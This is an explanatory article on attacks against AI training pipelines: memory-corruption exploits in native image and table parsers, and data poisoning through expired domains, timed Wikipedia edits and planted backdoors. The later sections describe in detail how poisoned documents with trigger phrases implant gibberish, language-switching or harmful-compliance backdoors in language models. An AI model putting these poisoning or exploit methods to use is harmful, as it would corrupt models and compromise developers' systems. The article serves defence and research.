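# How malicious files attack AI training pipelines through native parsing libraries, and how the pipelines are protected

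## How files from strangers become training data

An AI model learns from examples such as captioned images, video clips, documents and tables of numbers. Developers gather most of these examples from public websites and from datasets that other people have uploaded. A chain of programs called the training pipeline collects the files, parses and filters them, and feeds the result to a model in training.

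Anyone can post a picture or upload a dataset, so much of what enters a training pipeline is untrusted data, meaning an outsider could have chosen its content. Most of it is harmless, but a program has to open a file to check. A parser reads the file's structure, and a decoder turns a compressed file into pixels, sound samples or numbers. Researchers write most of a pipeline in Python, but the parsers and decoders are usually in native libraries, which are compiled to machine code, usually from C or C++, and called from Python. A single mistake in C or C++ code can let whoever made a file crash the program or take it over.

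### An image from the web

img2dataset, an open-source tool for building image collections, takes a list of web addresses, with captions where they exist, and downloads whatever each address returns. Ten machines running it took seven days to fetch the 5.8 billion images of LAION-5B, a public collection of image addresses and captions. That is about 9,500 images a second, too fast for people to look at them. The tool can compare each download with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever any byte of the file changes, and drop images that no longer match the list. This comparison is off by default, and it also discards good images that websites have altered slightly.

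Next the software has to work out what kind of file it has received. A file's name is unreliable evidence of its format, so image libraries look at the content. Pillow's *Security*, the threat model of a widely used Python image library, explains that Pillow identifies the format from magic bytes, the few bytes at the start of a file that mark its format. OpenCV, a C++ library for computer vision, also uses the content, according to the copy of its documentation that the robotics project WPILib publishes. Whoever made the file can therefore choose which parser reads it. Pillow has more than forty parsers, and a file named safe.png may hold a TIFF or JPEG 2000 image, which then goes to a different and potentially more dangerous parser.

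The parser reads the header, which gives the width, height and number of colour channels, and often includes notes from the camera. Then the decoder unpacks the pixels, which take up more space in memory than the compressed file does on disk. The median camera photo tested in *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (Iglovikov and Kosarevsky, 2026) took up 3.74 MiB on disk and had 12.19 megapixels. At three bytes per pixel, that is about 36.6 million bytes in memory, more than nine times the size of the file.

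Nearly all of this happens in native code. img2dataset depends on OpenCV, according to the package file in openEuler's *python img2dataset*. OpenCV's reference manual documents a function that decodes an image from a memory buffer. For particular formats, OpenCV calls older libraries, including libjpeg, libpng and libtiff. Pillow has about 87 C source files of its own and bundles a similar set of libraries, including libwebp for WebP images, FreeType for fonts and littlecms2 for colour profiles.

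img2dataset then shrinks each image to 256 by 256 pixels, saves it as a new JPEG and packs the results into archives of 10,000 images each. A user can also filter by smallest side, largest area or shape, although the default sets no upper limit on area. These filters need the image's width and height. The parser has therefore already run on a hostile file by the time a filter can reject it.

Saving each image as a new file protects the later machines, which receive a file written by the pipeline's own encoder instead of the stranger's original bytes. This is a form of sanitisation, which means checking, rejecting or rewriting input before other software relies on it. The machine that does the rewriting is still exposed, because it has to decode the original. Users can also turn this step off. The tool then keeps the files as they came and "will not even check if the image is valid", so the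 original bytes reach the training machines.

There, a loading program opens the archives and decodes every image a second time. In an example from WebDataset, a library that streams such archives, Pillow decodes each image, and further steps resize it to 224 by 224 pixels and convert it to a tensor, the array of numbers that a model takes as input. In PyTorch, a common framework for training models, the DataLoader runs several worker processes in parallel and groups their output into batches.

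### A dataset from a public hub

The other route begins with files that somebody has already packaged. Hugging Face, a company that hosts a public hub of models and datasets, offers a Python function that fetches a dataset and prepares it in one call. According to Hugging Face's *Build and load*, the function downloads the files, picks a loader from the file extension (unlike the image libraries), unpacks TAR, GZIP and ZIP archives automatically, reads the examples and stores them on disk as an Arrow table. Apache Arrow is a format, with a family of libraries, for holding tables column by column. *Fuzzing the Arrow C++ IPC implementation* (Pitrou, 2020) notes that the Python version also uses the C++ reader.

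The function checks that the expected files and number of examples have arrived. It can also compare SHA-256 hashes, but doesn't by default. These checks catch a broken download or a dataset that has changed. They are little help when the uploader is the attacker, because the malicious files match what was uploaded.

Hugging Face's *Load* also covers Parquet, a compressed table format, and HDF5, a container for large numerical arrays that is common in science. Both rely on native readers. Video columns need FFmpeg, a large C collection of audio and video decoders, according to Hugging Face's *Load video data*. One dataset may pass through several parsers in a row, as when a ZIP archive holds a Parquet table whose cells hold WebP images. The examples then go to the same DataLoader as the web images.

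### Why the decoders are in C and C++

Training pipelines use native parsing libraries mainly for speed. A graphics processor (GPU) that finishes one training step before the next batch is ready has to wait, and GPU time is expensive. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (Iglovikov, 2026) considers a model that needs 55 milliseconds per step. At 256 images per batch, it consumes about 18.2 batches, or roughly 4,650 images, a second. On a recipe that only crops the images, NVIDIA's DALI library, which splits decoding between the ordinary processor and the GPU, delivered 19.7 batches a second. Iglovikov's own library delivered 17.5, which is too few. The margin is thin even for optimised native code, and Python alone would be far slower. At a generous ten million values a second, a Python interpreter would need almost four seconds just to read every value in a 12-megapixel photo.

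The other reason is the formats. Many are decades old, and their established implementations are written in C and have been adapted to handle the odd files in circulation. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky tested their twelve decoders on 276 JPEGs from WhatsApp that contained an empty table marker. Eleven accepted every file and one rejected them all. A new decoder in a safer language has to reproduce much of this tolerance before it can replace an established one.

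Some libraries also leave out checks on purpose. Arrow's C++ readers for Arrow and Parquet data do not fully validate what they return. Apache Arrow's *Security Considerations* for the C++ library explains that validation can take a lot of computation and that trusted data does not need it. A program that reads untrusted files has to request the full check itself. The project's developers relied on a shared understanding of such rules for years before writing them down in Apache Arrow's *Introducing a Security Model for Arrow* (2026).

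### How a false header becomes a heap overflow

When a Python program tries to write past the end of a list, Python raises an error instead of writing. C has no such check. A C program calculates an address and writes there, and the write usually goes ahead even if the address is outside the memory meant for the data. Writing outside that memory is called memory corruption, and it can crash the program or give an attacker control of it.

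In an invented image format, one file's header gives a width and height of 100 pixels, with three bytes per pixel. The decoder multiplies these numbers and requests a 30,000-byte buffer from the heap, the region from which a running program takes blocks of memory as it needs them. But the compressed data unpacks to 120 rows, and this decoder keeps writing until the data runs out.

| Rows | Bytes written | Where they land |
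|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 30,000 | in the buffer |
| 101 to 120 | 6,000 | in whatever lies after the buffer |

This is a heap overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a dynamically allocated buffer and corrupts the memory next to it. The effect depends on what that memory holds. If it holds another image, that image changes. If it holds the records the program uses to track its memory, the program may crash later, when it tries to release a block. If it holds the address of code the program is about to run, an attacker who chose those 6,000 bytes carefully may be able to choose what runs.

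Checking before each write that the row is still within the declared height would prevent all of this. Such checks are easy to get wrong, though, because the program can miscalculate sizes even when the header is accurate. Suppose a header gives an image's size as 40,000 by 40,000 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, the buffer should have 4.8 billion bytes. But a 32-bit number can only count to about 4.3 billion before starting again from zero, so the program requests about 505 million bytes, roughly a tenth of what it needs. Programmers call this an integer overflow.

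Reading out of bounds is a related but milder problem. Arrow stores a column of text as one long run of bytes plus a list of offsets that mark where each value begins and ends. If a file contains an offset that points outside the run, the reader fetches whatever memory lies there. Apache Arrow's *Security Considerations* for the format lists a crash and a leak of confidential information as possible results.

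To take control of a program, an attacker has to know where its code and data are in memory. Operating systems therefore load programs at unpredictable addresses, a defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR), and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. ASLR makes an attack harder but doesn't remove the flaw. In *Summoning Demons* (2017), a study of exploitable bugs in machine learning software, Stevens, Hong and colleagues switched ASLR off for one demonstration and noted that a real attacker could get round it with a second flaw that reveals addresses. An out-of-bounds read is one kind of flaw that can do this.

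Developers look for these mistakes by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically altered inputs and recording any failures. Good fuzzers track which parts of the code each input reaches and build new inputs from those that reach new parts. A companion tool such as AddressSanitizer stops the program at the first bad memory access, which might otherwise go unnoticed. Arrow's maintainers, for example, submitted their C++ reader to OSS-Fuzz, a continuous fuzzing service.

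A disclosed flaw usually receives a CVE, a public identifier that lets everyone who ships the code see which versions to replace. This matters more than usual here because Pillow bundles image libraries, so a fix in one of them reaches a pipeline only when Pillow's maintainers release a build that contains it and somebody installs that build. Maintainers also differ on what counts as a vulnerability. In the security policy for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, the developers list the formats they consider safe for untrusted input. The list includes PNG, GIF, WAV and CSV, but not JPEG, the most common photo format on the web. The developers tell users to isolate the processing of every other format, and they do not treat a bug in parsing one of those formats as a vulnerability.

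### What an attacker gains

What an attacker gains from a flaw depends on what the machine can access. A machine that downloads images usually needs the keys to a cloud storage account, and img2dataset's documentation shows a settings file with an access key and its secret in plain text. A training machine can access both the dataset and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Training programs save the weights to disk at intervals.

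A crash is the easiest result for an attacker to get and the easiest for the victim to notice. Python's normal error handling cannot catch a crash inside a native library, so the whole process dies and the archive it was writing is lost. If the job restarts and meets the same file, it can crash again. An attacker can also exhaust a machine's memory without exploiting a bug, because Arrow and Parquet files can expand enormously when a program reads them. Neither attack exposes keys or weights, but both waste time, which is expensive on a large GPU cluster.

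The second outcome is silently altered data. The program keeps running, but some examples have changed. Stevens and colleagues point out that the victim may have trouble detecting this, since typically nothing else goes wrong. It doesn't help an attacker who wants credentials, but it is very useful to one who wants to influence the model, because the stray bytes may overwrite examples that honest people supplied. Weights are harder to reach when separate worker processes do the decoding, because the operating system keeps the workers' memory apart from that of the training process. That protection disappears if decoding runs inside the training process.

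A malicious file can expose local files without causing a memory error. An HDF5 file can name other files as the place where its data is stored, and a program that follows the reference reads them with its own permissions. Heber (2026), who directs The HDF Group, the organisation behind the format, wrote after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face that this feature had worked as documented. The central conclusion of the group's HDF5 audit, announced in *Released*, was that "HDF5 input is not necessarily inert data." Rewriting the library in a memory-safe language would not prevent these reads.

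The attacker still needs a way to see the result, such as a website that displays rows of the dataset. Credentials are then the best target, because a key is only a few dozen characters long and may give access to many other systems. A large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so they are hard to extract through a table preview. Out-of-bounds reads are less reliable than file references. In one advisory, Apache Arrow's maintainers judged that a flaw would most likely cause random crashes or memory corruption, and thought an attacker could not easily control the conditions needed for a targeted leak.

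Code execution includes all the others. Remote code execution means that an outsider gets a machine to run instructions of their choosing. TensorFlow's policy gives the example of a malicious video that exploits a flaw in the code that handles videos. The attacker's instructions run with the same rights as the decoding process, so they can read the storage keys, change the dataset, copy the weights and try to reach other machines. A defender can reduce those rights. PyTorch's security policy, which Debian's *SECURITY.md* reproduces, advises giving a model only the permissions it strictly needs. A sandbox does the same for a decoder by limiting which files, network addresses and system functions it can reach.

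### Poisoning and exploits

People more often associate malicious training data with data poisoning than with attacks on parsers. In data poisoning, an attacker places chosen examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase or a small mark in an image. A poisoned file is valid and every parser reads it correctly, but the model learns something harmful from it.

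An exploit attacks the software before any learning takes place. It needs a particular flaw in a particular version of a library, but one file may be enough. Stevens and colleagues call such attacks "strictly more powerful" than the classic ones, mainly because memory corruption can let an attacker change the entire feature matrix, the table of numbers into which the software turns everybody's examples. Someone who poisons a dataset controls only the examples they supply. The claim holds only while the flaw exists. Poisoning does not depend on a bug, so updating a library does not stop it.

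The two attacks also need different remedies. A patch fixes the vulnerability that an exploit used, but the owner must still replace any stolen keys. Updating libraries does not fix a poisoned model, which the owner may have to retrain on cleaner data. An attacker who gains code execution on the machine that prepares the data can also combine the two attacks, rewriting captions across the whole collection to plant a backdoor without having to get any poisoned examples past the filters.

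## Experiments on placing chosen files in public training sets

Poisoning and parser exploits both begin when an attacker gets a chosen file into somebody else's pipeline. Most researchers who studied poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter part of the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could actually get chosen data into a well-known dataset. They found two ways, one of which costs about $60.

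### Buying an address that a dataset already lists

Many large image datasets, including LAION-5B, list the web addresses of images instead of containing the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 408 million addresses with captions. Publishing a list avoids the storage costs and the copyright and privacy problems of redistributing other people's pictures. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later.

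Whoever controls a web address at the time of download decides what the downloader receives. Website owners rent their domain names, and if they stop paying, anyone can register the name. The new owner can then answer a request for the old picture with any file. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list of addresses and the person who downloads from it see different content at the same address. The attacker doesn't need to know when a download will happen, since the file can stay on the server for as long as the attacker keeps the domain. The attacker can't change the captions or the list itself, which limits poisoning but doesn't matter to someone who only wants to break the decoder.

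The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, then checked whether a registrar was offering it for sale. The last column below shows the minimum share of images that an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most images per dollar.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
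|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets are generally easier to alter because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of each dataset, which is about 41,000 images for LAION-400M.

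The attack works only if people still download these datasets, so the researchers bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests, answering every image request with a "not found" error. They counted a visitor as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses under their control and those addresses made up at least half of its requests to their domains. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. About 77% of the traffic carried the user-agent string built into img2dataset, so an attacker would have a good idea of what software was downloading the files.

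Carlini and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who cannot change the captions can still poison a model. They chose ten target words and, for each one, found 1,000 captions that contained the word and belonged to web addresses that could be bought cheaply. They replaced all 1,000 pictures with a single unrelated image in their own copy of LAION-400M, then trained a model that learns to match pictures with captions. The model gave the image the wrong label for 60% of the targets, although the 1,000 pictures were only 0.00025% of the dataset. A similar attack made an image generator's safety filter flag harmless pictures as pornographic in 90% of cases. An attacker who controls the served file could also plant pictures that change when a pipeline resizes them.

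"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports no sign that anyone had already bought expired domains to carry out this kind of attack. One domain in Conceptual Captions 3M had changed hands and its pictures had changed too, but the new owner was just showing advertisements. The evidence for LAION-400M is weaker because the researchers did not have the original files and could inspect only a few thousand of the more than four million domains that hosted at least one altered picture. Because they were looking for swapped pictures, they could also have missed a domain that sent a crafted file to dataset downloaders and an ordinary picture to everyone else.

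TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who encourage each other to publish corrupted material for future models to train on. It also notes that companies filter their data and that commercial systems are hard to poison.

### Timing an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't have the problem of lapsed domains, but attackers can target the snapshots that developers train on instead of the live site. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs the encyclopedia, takes a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot program copies the page stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for attacks that exploit this.

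The attacker has to know when the program will reach a particular article. Several jobs run in parallel, and each works through its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a speed that barely changes between snapshots. Wikimedia publishes the start time, so the prediction is simple:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the program copied the article last time − start of the last snapshot)

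Wikimedia does not publish when it copied each article, but the researchers worked it out from the edit history. Wikimedia must have copied an article between the last edit that appears in the snapshot and the first one that doesn't. Edits to neighbouring articles narrow the interval. Most of the resulting predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

An attacker has to edit an article shortly before the snapshot, because editors may revert an earlier edit and the snapshot misses a later one. From 18 months of edit records, the researchers estimated that about 32% of reversions take more than an hour. They combined this with the prediction errors and concluded that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the median was 8.2%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and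 they expect edit limits and IP bans to keep attackers below these percentages. Wikimedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot back to give editors time to remove bad edits. With a wait of a day instead of five minutes, editors would remove 90% of bad edits instead of 50%.

Editing articles is much less useful for attacking a parser than buying an expired domain. The domain's owner chooses every byte of the files it serves, while an editor chooses only the words in an article and Wikimedia's software writes the file that contains them.

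### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier experiments on poisoning a model's pretraining (initial training) data usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. For a large model that would be an enormous amount of text, so poisoning seemed to get harder as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

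The researchers tried to plant a backdoor that makes a language model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

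The experiments measured success by how much perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a piece of text is, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the score rose by more than 200 in every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

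Other backdoors followed the same pattern. The researchers resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned a chat model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

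Souly and colleagues trained no models larger than 13 billion parameters from scratch, and they tested only simple backdoors. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Their German backdoor weakened when they continued training on clean text.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the comments made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction training, the gap fell to 2.6 points. The bias didn't depend on a trigger, so the result doesn't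 settle whether a backdoor would also fade.

Graf and colleagues also tested a step that some developers use, in which a language model rewrites web text before training. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. A developer who rewrites all web text might therefore be safe from the exact attack that Souly and colleagues demonstrated but still be exposed to well-written false claims.

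In its account of the 250-document study, Anthropic argues that attackers' main obstacle is getting their data into a training set, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could always make that page longer.

### Why one file can be enough for an exploit

A poisoner who needs 250 documents in the training set has to get all 250 past the filters, while an attacker exploiting a decoder flaw needs only one file to reach a vulnerable decoder.

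Suppose a filter keeps 1% of files at random and an attacker plants 300 copies of a crafted image. The chance that at least one copy gets through is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. On average three get through, which is too few for a poisoner who needs 250 and would therefore have to plant about 25,000.

Real filters don't choose at random. They usually treat identical files the same way, and many pipelines delete duplicates, so 300 exact copies might have no better chance than one. An attacker would have to vary them. But some developers publish their filters, so an attacker can test files before planting any. The real probability that at least one file gets through could be well above or below 95%. Either way, a low acceptance rate is little protection against an attacker who needs only one success.

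Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The program that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training set has to try about 192,000 pages, but about 2,300 attempts give a 95% chance of placing one. A text comment cannot carry a crafted image, so these figures only show how many more attempts it takes to place 250 pages than to place one.

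A filter may also act too late. Graf and colleagues ran text extraction before any filtering, as the pipeline they studied does, so the extraction program had already parsed every page that the filters went on to reject. The same applies to img2dataset's size limits, and to any filter that scores how well a picture matches its caption, which needs decoded pixels. In the example, the machine that decodes the pictures opens all 300 files even though only 1% are accepted, so the filter protects only the machines further along. Only checks that don't open the file, such as blocking certain web addresses, limiting download size or comparing hashes, come early enough to help.

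### Comparing files with recorded hashes

Carlini and colleagues proposed that whoever compiles a dataset counter split-view poisoning by publishing a SHA-256 hash next to each address, so that downloaders can discard any file that has changed. Hashing reads a file's bytes without interpreting them, so if this check runs before the decoder, a swapped file never reaches the vulnerable code.

Before the study, only PubFig and FaceScrub came with image hashes, and most of the download scripts people used for them ignored the hashes. After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, published SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also wrote the img2dataset option that checks them. Three other large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

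The main reason not to enforce hash checks is the amount of data they discard. When researchers downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the hashes of the original 2018 files. Websites had re-encoded, cropped or resized most of the others, or uploaded better versions. A developer who enforced the check would lose 1.8 million images, 62% of those still available, nearly all of them presumably harmless. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

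A perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when an image does, would keep more of the data. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on one because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash. It is also a poor defence against exploits, since software has to decode an image before computing its perceptual hash.

Hashes of either kind, like the checks in Hugging Face's loading function, don't protect against content that was malicious from the start. An attacker can plant a malicious file before anyone records its hash by listing a new site for crawlers to find, by buying a domain that lapses while the dataset's compiler is still collecting, or by uploading the dataset themselves, as in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Downloaders also have to trust whoever publishes the hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs of addresses, captions and hashes,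 so that a dishonest or compromised maintainer could not secretly give different people different lists.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. They compared this to memory corruption, which still causes trouble because people keep using languages that aren't memory-safe. Their description of practice is persuasive. The reviewers were right that split-view poisoning has a known remedy, but developers who use it lose a lot of data.

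### What governments advise

On 22 May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance called *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025). According to the US law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance concentrates on three risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling the data it was trained on.

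The agencies advise organisations to check where their data came from and who has handled it since. They also recommend authenticating sources, screening data, asking vendors for assurances and using digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. For third-party models, according to CPO Magazine, the agencies suggest using only providers that can formally certify the integrity of their data.

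The agencies cover both split-view and frontrunning poisoning. CPO Magazine describes both as methods malicious actors have been seen using, but Carlini and colleagues found no case of split-view poisoning in the two datasets they searched, and they showed only in theory that frontrunning could work.

This advice suits an organisation that buys data from a few identifiable suppliers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) says it is mainly for organisations that use AI systems in their daily operations, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The advice is much harder to follow for a dataset like LAION-400M, whose pictures come from 5.6 million domains. Most of the domains' owners do not know that they are supplying data, and they are unlikely to digitally sign their pictures. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from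 a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, nevertheless repeats the warning about expired domains and urges organisations to vet their sources and keep validating what they download.

Provenance checks and signatures establish who sent a file, but a reputable supplier can unknowingly pass on a malicious one. Screening can catch some of these files, but a machine that parses files to screen them needs as much protection as the machine that trains the model.

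## The first searches for exploitable bugs in machine learning software, 2016 to 2017

An attacker who gets a crafted file into a pipeline still needs a flawed program to open it. Stevens and colleagues at the University of Maryland were among the first to look for such flaws in machine learning software. They had reported bugs to OpenCV's maintainers by January 2016 and published the full set in 2017. They were more interested in bugs that make a program give wrong answers while it seems to work normally than in the usual target, bugs that let an attacker take over a machine.

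### Where a learning system can be attacked

The group assumed an attacker who can read a machine learning program's source code and supply some of its inputs, but cannot stop honest people from supplying the rest. They then divided a typical program into stages and considered how a bug in each stage could help this attacker.

The first stage, feature extraction, turns raw files into a table called the feature matrix. During training, a prediction function applies the current model to this table, a cost function measures how far the predictions are from the right answers, and a minimisation algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the cost. The program repeats these steps until the model is accurate enough, then saves the model and loads it later to make predictions. Clustering programs, which group similar items without right answers to learn from, skip the training loop and compare the rows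 of the table directly.

Parsers and decoders belong to feature extraction, the only stage that reads outside data, so every attack from outside has to start there. A bug at this stage can cause wrong predictions, wrong clusters, a crash or code execution. The later stages do arithmetic, so their typical bugs are numerical. A value can become too large or too small for its type, lose digits in a conversion, or turn into NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation such as the square root of a negative number. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so the error spreads. If the cost function keeps returning NaN for the training examples, the minimisation algorithm can run forever without improving the model.

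A memory error in feature extraction can let one file change the data extracted from others. Suppose a program sorts 10,000 malware reports into families. An attacker who submits one report normally controls one row of the data, but if parsing that report corrupts memory, the attacker may be able to change any of the other 9,999 rows. Retraining the model does not remove the bug, because the bug doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

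A stray write can reach further than a poisoned row, but it is harder to control because where it lands depends on the memory layout, whereas a poisoner knows exactly what their own row will contain. The group avoided part of this difficulty by turning off address space layout randomization (ASLR) for the demonstration.

### Steered fuzzing

An ordinary fuzzer is poor at finding silent mistakes because it looks for crashes. A face detector that misses a face simply reports that there are no faces and exits normally. Stevens and colleagues got round this by turning the wrong answer into a crash, a technique they call steered fuzzing. They applied it to OpenCV's sample face detection program in four steps:

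1. They chose a starting image with a known answer, a head-and-shoulders photo in which the program found a face.
2. They hid ordinary crashes. A handler around the parsing code caught the operating system's signal for an illegal memory access and ended the program as though nothing had gone wrong.
3. After the detection step, they added a check that deliberately crashes the program if it has found no faces.
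4. They ran American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a common fuzzer that tracks code coverage, without modifying it. AFL altered the image over and over, and the crashes it recorded now came from images in which the program had missed the face.

After trying 10.1 million altered versions, AFL produced a JPEG that Google Photos displayed properly but OpenCV garbled, which made the detector miss the face. The method produced such images in all five trials. An attacker can run the millions of attempts on their own computer, and the finished file then works the first time against a program with the same rendering bug. The file is a correctly formed JPEG, so a check for damaged images lets it through.

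Steered fuzzing can search for any condition that a programmer can write as a check. The group also used it on Malheur, a program that sorts malware into families using reports of what each sample did. Malheur can read these reports from archive files, which it opens with libarchive, a C library for ZIP and similar formats. In one place, Malheur decided where in memory to write using a number that depended on the input and wasn't properly checked. The group added a check that crashed the program whenever such a write was about to hit the feature matrix. AFL could then search for archives that changed the rows for other people's samples. A malware author could use such an archive to hide their own sample among the wrong families or to overwhelm analysts with false matches.

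Malheur calculates some values as 64-bit numbers and stores them as 32-bit numbers, which hold fewer than half as many digits. The group used the technique to search for inputs that lost enough precision to change the clusters, but found none.

### Seven bugs and the maintainers' response

The group found seven bugs in four programs and exploited six of them.

| Program | Bug | Effect | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
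| OpenCV | Heap corruption that makes the program free the same memory twice | Code execution | CVE-2016-1516 |
| OpenCV | Heap corruption when the program frees an image's memory | Crash | CVE-2016-1517 |
| OpenCV | Incomplete drawing of some JPEGs | Missed faces | None |
| libarchive | Heap corruption on a crafted archive | Code execution | CVE-2016-1541 |
| Malheur | Faulty bounds check | Altered feature matrix, wrong clusters | None |
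| Malheur | Precision lost in a conversion | None achieved | None |
| scikit-learn | Precision lost when number types are mixed | Wrong predictions | None |

AFL did not work with Python, so the group found the bug in scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, by reading its source code. They mixed two Python number types in the training data in a way that passed the library's checks. Very large numbers then lost digits in a conversion, which drastically changed the trained model. The researchers passed the values to the library from their own Python code, so the demonstration is weak evidence that a stranger's file could do the same.

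The OpenCV fuzzing also produced 3,197 images that crashed the library. The group tested a simple defence, loading each image in the Python Imaging Library, Pillow's predecessor, and discarding any that failed to load. Seven got through, which is 0.22%, not the 0.0022% the group reported. Flickr's image software accepted six of the crashing images.

These results are hard to reconcile with the group's statement that most of the crashing images were valid. The Python library treated nearly all of them as damaged, although a few that loaded normally could still crash OpenCV. The low miss rate doesn't show that the check would stop an attacker, because it was measured on images that a fuzzer happened to produce, and an attacker would send only the seven that pass. Like other filters that decode files, the check also exposes the machine that runs it to malicious files.

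The libarchive flaw had the widest reach, since Linux distributions and Apple's OS X included the library. In a vulnerability note for CERT, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, Wassermann (2016) credited two of the Maryland researchers with reporting it. The Maryland group attributed the flaw to the handling of .tar.gz archives, but Wassermann's note concerns ZIP files, and *CVE-2016-1541*, a report from Cisco's security research group, Talos, traces the heap overflow to libarchive's ZIP code. Libarchive's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 3.2.0 in May 2016. Malheur's maintainer had already fixed the bounds check in March.

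The OpenCV bugs took longer to resolve, and the people involved explained the delay differently. Stevens and colleagues wrote that by 27 January 2016 OpenCV's maintainers had acknowledged all three and planned to fix them in later releases. Bonaccorso (2017) complained in *Bug#872043*, a report to the Linux distribution Debian, that the people who reported CVE-2016-1516 were not helping OpenCV's developers identify the fault and had not answered several reminders. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* that OpenCV's developers had not confirmed the Maryland findings. These accounts are compatible if the maintainers accepted the reports but could not find the faulty code from them. Fixes eventually reached users, and Debian's *CVE-2016-1516* marks the flaw as fixed in the releases it lists.

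The Maryland group also noticed that CVEs went only to bugs that caused crashes or code execution. Maintainers labelled many of the others, which led to wrong predictions or wrong clusters, as WONTFIX. The group concluded that people misunderstood the threat. The maintainers' position is easier to defend for the lost precision, which looks like an ordinary accuracy problem until somebody shows that an outsider can trigger it. The lack of a CVE for Malheur's bounds-check bug is much harder to defend, because the bug let a crafted archive overwrite other people's data.

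Responsibility was also unclear. The researchers asked whether Malheur's maintainers should have to worry about bugs in libarchive, and whether OpenCV should run slower to handle invalid files that its users failed to filter out. The same question comes up many times in a training pipeline, because each library may rely on another to do the checking.

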